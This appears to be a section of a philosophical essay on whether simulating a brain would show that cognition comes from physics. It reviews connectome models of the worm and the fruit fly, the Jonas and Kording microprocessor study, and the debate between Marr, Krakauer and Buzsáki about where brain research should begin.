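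## Whether a complete model of a brain would settle it

Suppose engineers copy a woman's brain into a computer, neuron by neuron, and connect the copy to a simulated body. They tell the copy a telephone number in the morning, and it dials the number in the afternoon. The engineers might say they have shown that remembering comes from physical parts, and never had to define remembering to do so.

In 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, made a similar claim about a fly. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain, and released a video of the brain controlling a virtual fly's body. In the announcement, reposted as Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, the company credited the behaviour to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics".

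### What we could learn by watching

The engineers argue that the parts are physical and the whole thinks, so thinking comes from physical parts. This argument depends on someone recognising that the whole thinks. People who disagree about what remembering involves could agree on every number in the computer and still disagree about whether the copy remembers, just as they disagree about whether *E. coli* does.

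The engineers could reply that they don't need to recognise anything in the copy, because the woman remembers and the copy is exact. This reply assumes the dependence claim they wanted to prove, that an exact copy must have the same cognition as the original. They would even need a stronger assumption, because a computer chip is physically very unlike a brain and shares only its pattern of organisation.

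The experiment also might not distinguish weak from strong emergence, because under Broad's trans-ordinal laws the right parts in the right arrangement would think too. Emergentists already accept that ordinary matter can form a brain, as it does during pregnancy.

A simulation, unlike a pregnancy, can test whether an extra force moves the woman's finger, because programmers choose which laws it follows. If they included only the laws for electrons and nuclei and the copy still dialled the number, they would have good evidence that there is no such force. Deutsch's argument implies that this simulation is possible in principle. But if the programmers used rules for whole neurons, which physiologists had worked out by measuring living cells, those rules would already include the effects of any extra force inside the cells.

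Even a perfect copy might not tell its makers why it worked. Two researchers tested this on a much simpler machine.

### A chip with nothing hidden

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Other people had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and written a simulation accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as behaviours of an animal, and used neuroscientists' methods to find out how the chip produced them.

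First they disabled one transistor at a time, by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Disabling any one of another 200 stopped two games, and any one of another 186 stopped only one. Each of those 186 helps with some simple operation, such as adding, that the game happens to need, but a neuroscientist might conclude that some of them were for Donkey Kong.

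They then recorded the chip's activity:

- Some transistors switched on most often when the latest dot on the screen had a certain brightness, much as some neurons in the visual system respond most to certain sights. Jonas and Kording examined five of these and knew that none was directly involved in setting the brightness.
- Average activity in different regions had rhythms that looked like brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation.
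- A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. In Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction.
- They reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory.

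So the methods found some real features of the chip, but none of them revealed the organisation that students of electrical engineering learn. A processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding two numbers. The part that adds consists of logic gates, which consist of transistors. Jonas and Kording say they could have searched for adders if they had known that the chip had them.

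Brains may be organised differently from the chip. Jonas and Kording agree that neurons are slower than transistors but far more of them work at once, that each neuron has many more inputs, and that brains evolved while a small team designed the chip. If parts of the brain are more specialised than transistors, we should learn more from damage to them. Jonas and Kording respond that this specialisation is only rough, and they see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains.

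That reply goes too far, since psychologists learned a great deal about memory from Henry Molaison's operation. But Brenda Milner made her discoveries by giving him different tasks, whereas Jonas and Kording only watched games start up. They acknowledge that they would have learned more from disabling transistors if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running. Their study is better evidence against collecting data without well-chosen tasks than against the methods themselves.

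The simulator also shows that someone can predict a system without being able to explain it. It calculates the voltage on every wire, and nobody doubts that the games depend on the transistors, yet someone could run the simulator for years without learning what an adder is. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect artificial intelligence to help produce better simulations and a new, "functionally grounded" definition of understanding the brain. If being able to predict a brain counted as understanding it, then by the same standard anyone with this simulator would already understand the chip.

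### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long. Most adults have the same 302 neurons. Biologists published a nearly complete map of the connections between these neurons in 1986, and Lav Varshney and colleagues later filled in many of the gaps. They wrote in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009) that such a map is probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but may not be sufficient.

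Research on the worm has supported their caution. Researchers still use it as a standard test case, most recently in *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026), but they find it hard to predict the worm's behaviour from its wiring. When they stimulate one neuron and record the others, the activity often doesn't spread as expected from the wiring map. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they aren't directly connected to. The map also doesn't show how each neuron responds to its inputs.

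### Two models of the fly

Fruit flies have hundreds of times as many neurons as the worm, yet a very simple model of the fly's brain has worked surprisingly well. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,000 neurons using a map of their connections. Each neuron's voltage, *v*, follows the equation

*τ* d*v*/d*t* = *v*₀ − *v* + *g*,

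where *g* is the input from other neurons, *v*₀ is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and *τ* is 20 milliseconds. Without input, the voltage drifts back to *v*₀. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. Each time a neuron fires, it changes *g* in the neurons it connects to by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse (a point of contact between two neurons). The change is positive or negative depending on which chemical the first neuron releases. Input fades within milliseconds, so a single spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through about 160 synapses. Usually several inputs have to arrive close together.

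When the researchers activated the model's sugar-tasting neurons, this activated a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. When they shuffled the connection strengths, this happened in only one of 100 simulations. The model also predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons, which others had thought attracted flies to food, would discourage feeding. Experiments on real flies confirmed this.

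Shiu and colleagues could test 164 predictions, and 91 per cent were right. This figure slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because many of the predictions came from an experiment that tested whether activating each of 106 types of neuron would extend the proboscis. The model was right about 101 types, but only 14 had any effect, so always answering "no" would have been right about 92. Without this experiment the model's accuracy was 84 per cent, which is still good for a model with only one adjustable number, the 0.275 millivolts. It did badly with neurons that inhibit others, because its neurons are silent until something stimulates them.

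Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled 64 types of cell that help a fly see movement. They took the connections from maps and set 734 other numbers, such as how quickly each type of cell responds, by training the model to detect motion in film clips. They then compared its cells with those in 26 earlier studies of real flies. Biologists already knew whether 32 of the types respond more to light or to dark, and the ten best versions of the model, taken together, got all 32 right. These versions also correctly identified the cells known to respond to movement in particular directions.

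The wiring alone was not enough to produce this result. With random values for the 734 numbers, the model still predicted responses to light and dark well, but not responses to direction. The researchers therefore had to say what the circuit was for before they could work out how it worked. This is much like the first step in Kim's method, though they described only one of the circuit's functions.

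Detecting motion well did not guarantee the right mechanism either. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the model. One type of cell prefers upward movement in real flies, but in some versions it preferred downward movement. On average, these versions had less than half a per cent more error than those that got the direction right.

### Simulated brains in simulated bodies

Eon's demonstration gave the fly model a body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the brain model was the one published in 2024 and that Eon had not released the new part, which connected that model to the body.

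Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed why that part matters. They connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly's body, even though worms have no legs. Signals from 148 sensors in the body went to the worm's sensory neurons through random connections. A separate artificial network learned to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements like those of real flies. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one.

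Brunton and colleagues conclude that lifelike behaviour can come from a biologically meaningless model. They suggest that a random network could have replaced the worm's brain, since all the learning happened in the added network. Their reviewers pointed out that they had not tested this, and that the worm's neurons might contribute a real rhythm that suits walking. One reviewer asked how they could have known the model was useless if they hadn't known it from the start.

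The same problem affects the many demonstrations that followed the release of a map of the male fly's nervous system in September 2026. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined videos of simulated flies playing computer games. The maker of one said its fly had trained on a single song and could not play others. In several demonstrations, the fly's wiring hardly mattered because a flexible program trained on top of it produced the behavior.

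Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, avoided this by not training their network. They used a map of 172,433 neurons in a female fly's brain and nerve cord, kept the numbers from the 2024 model, and put the network in a simulated body. The simulated fly found 95 per cent of odour sources behind various walls. When they kept each neuron's number of connections but changed which neurons it connected to, the fly found only 18 per cent. This comparison, of the kind Brunton's reviewers had asked for, shows that the real wiring matters.

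But the wiring contributed less to the fly's steering than these figures suggest. The researchers wrote a rule by hand that turns the fly based on a comparison of the odour on its left and right. The simulated brain supplies one number, which sets how strongly the fly approaches or avoids the odour. When the researchers fixed this number near its usual value, flies with scrambled wiring reached most of the sources in a test arena.

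They also tried to teach the simulated flies to avoid an odour by weakening certain connections whenever a punishment signal arrived together with the odour. Before training, all 20 flies reached the source of the odour, and afterwards none did. However, flies that received the punishment signal without the odour also learned to avoid it. The neurons that should have responded to the odour were firing all the time, so the training did not depend on the odour being present. After the researchers cut the strength of one class of connection to 15 per cent of what the map implied, only the flies that had received the odour and the punishment signal together learned to avoid the odour.

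The trained flies behaved the same way in both cases, so the researchers could not have told the cases apart just by watching. They had to know that learning about an odour means more than avoiding it afterwards.

### How far the models are from physics

| Model | Measured | Fitted or trained | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly brain (2024) | Connections and numbers of synapses | The effect of one synapse | All neurons work alike and are silent at rest |
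| Fly motion vision (2024) | Connections among 64 cell types | 734 numbers and a network that reads out the motion | The wiring repeats exactly across the eye |
| Worm brain in a fly's body (2026) | The worm's connections and real flies' leg movements | The network that moves the legs | Random connections from the body to the brain |
| Fly brain and nerve cord in a body (2026) | Connections and numbers of synapses | Nothing new | The 2024 model's neurons, and rules for smelling, turning and walking |

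The models also rely on estimates of whether each connection excites or inhibits the next neuron, and some of these estimates are wrong. In the untrained model, for instance, two cells excite the odour neurons that they inhibit in real flies.

These models represent each neuron, which contains trillions of atoms, by one or two changing quantities, rather than starting from microphysics. Their successes are evidence that fairly simple neurons, connected in the right way, can produce some of a fly's behaviour. That would be an important part of any derivation of cognition from physics, but the derivation would also require deriving neurons' behaviour from the laws that atoms obey. Because the models don't do this, Broad could have accepted every result in the table.

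A copy of a person's brain is much further away. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* says that mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain is not yet possible.

### Where brain research should begin

David Marr, who studied vision, argued in 1982 that we need to understand a system like the brain at three levels. The first is what the system computes and why. An adding machine, for example, computes sums. The second is the procedure it follows, such as adding the units and carrying the ten. The third is how transistors or neurons carry out that procedure. Marr thought that trying to understand vision by studying only neurons was like trying to understand flight by studying only feathers.

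In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) argue that neuroscientists rely too much on switching neurons on and off, which can show that a neuron is necessary for some behaviour without showing what it contributes. They think researchers should usually first work out what a behaviour achieves and which processes make it up.

One of their examples is the slow movement of people with Parkinson's disease. Researchers, including Krakauer, had asked patients to reach for targets at set speeds. The patients could reach as quickly and accurately as healthy people, but they needed more attempts to produce enough fast movements. This suggested they were less inclined to move fast, rather than unable to. Someone seeking the cause in the brain would then look for whatever determines how much effort a movement seems worth.

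György Buzsáki thinks that starting from behaviour and psychology has misled neuroscientists. In *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem* (2020), an essay he wrote about twenty years before publishing it, he complains that they inherited words such as "memory" from everyday psychology and then looked for a place in the brain for each one. He says they also use the same word for what they want to explain and for the explanation, as when someone says we remember because we have memory. He would rather start from what the brain does and derive the categories from that.

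An experiment that Buzsáki's own group reported in 2008 illustrates his point. Rats had to alternate between left and right turns in a maze, and run in a wheel for several seconds between turns. While a rat ran in the wheel, cells in its hippocampus fired in a sequence that depended on which way the rat was about to turn. We could call this remembering the last turn or planning the next one, but their firing gives us no reason to think that these are two different processes.

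In *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, Poeppel and Adolfi (2020) reply that Buzsáki is too pessimistic about connecting psychology with neuroscience, and they reject his plan to start with the brain. Poeppel was one of Krakauer's co-authors.

The microprocessor example partly supports both Buzsáki and Marr. Donkey Kong and Space Invaders are different behaviours, but the chip has no separate parts for them, so someone who began with a list of games would have looked for the wrong things. Buzsáki makes the same complaint about starting with terms like "memory" and "planning". But Jonas and Kording started from the chip's activity and never found the adders. They needed to know what adding was and why a processor might do it, which is Marr's first level of analysis.

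In practice, Buzsáki's group also started from more than brain activity. They trained the rats to alternate, and learned what the sequences meant by checking which way each rat turned. Someone who studied the copied woman's neurons in this way might decide that "remembering" was a poor name for what the neurons did, but only by comparing their activity with the number she heard and the number she dialled.
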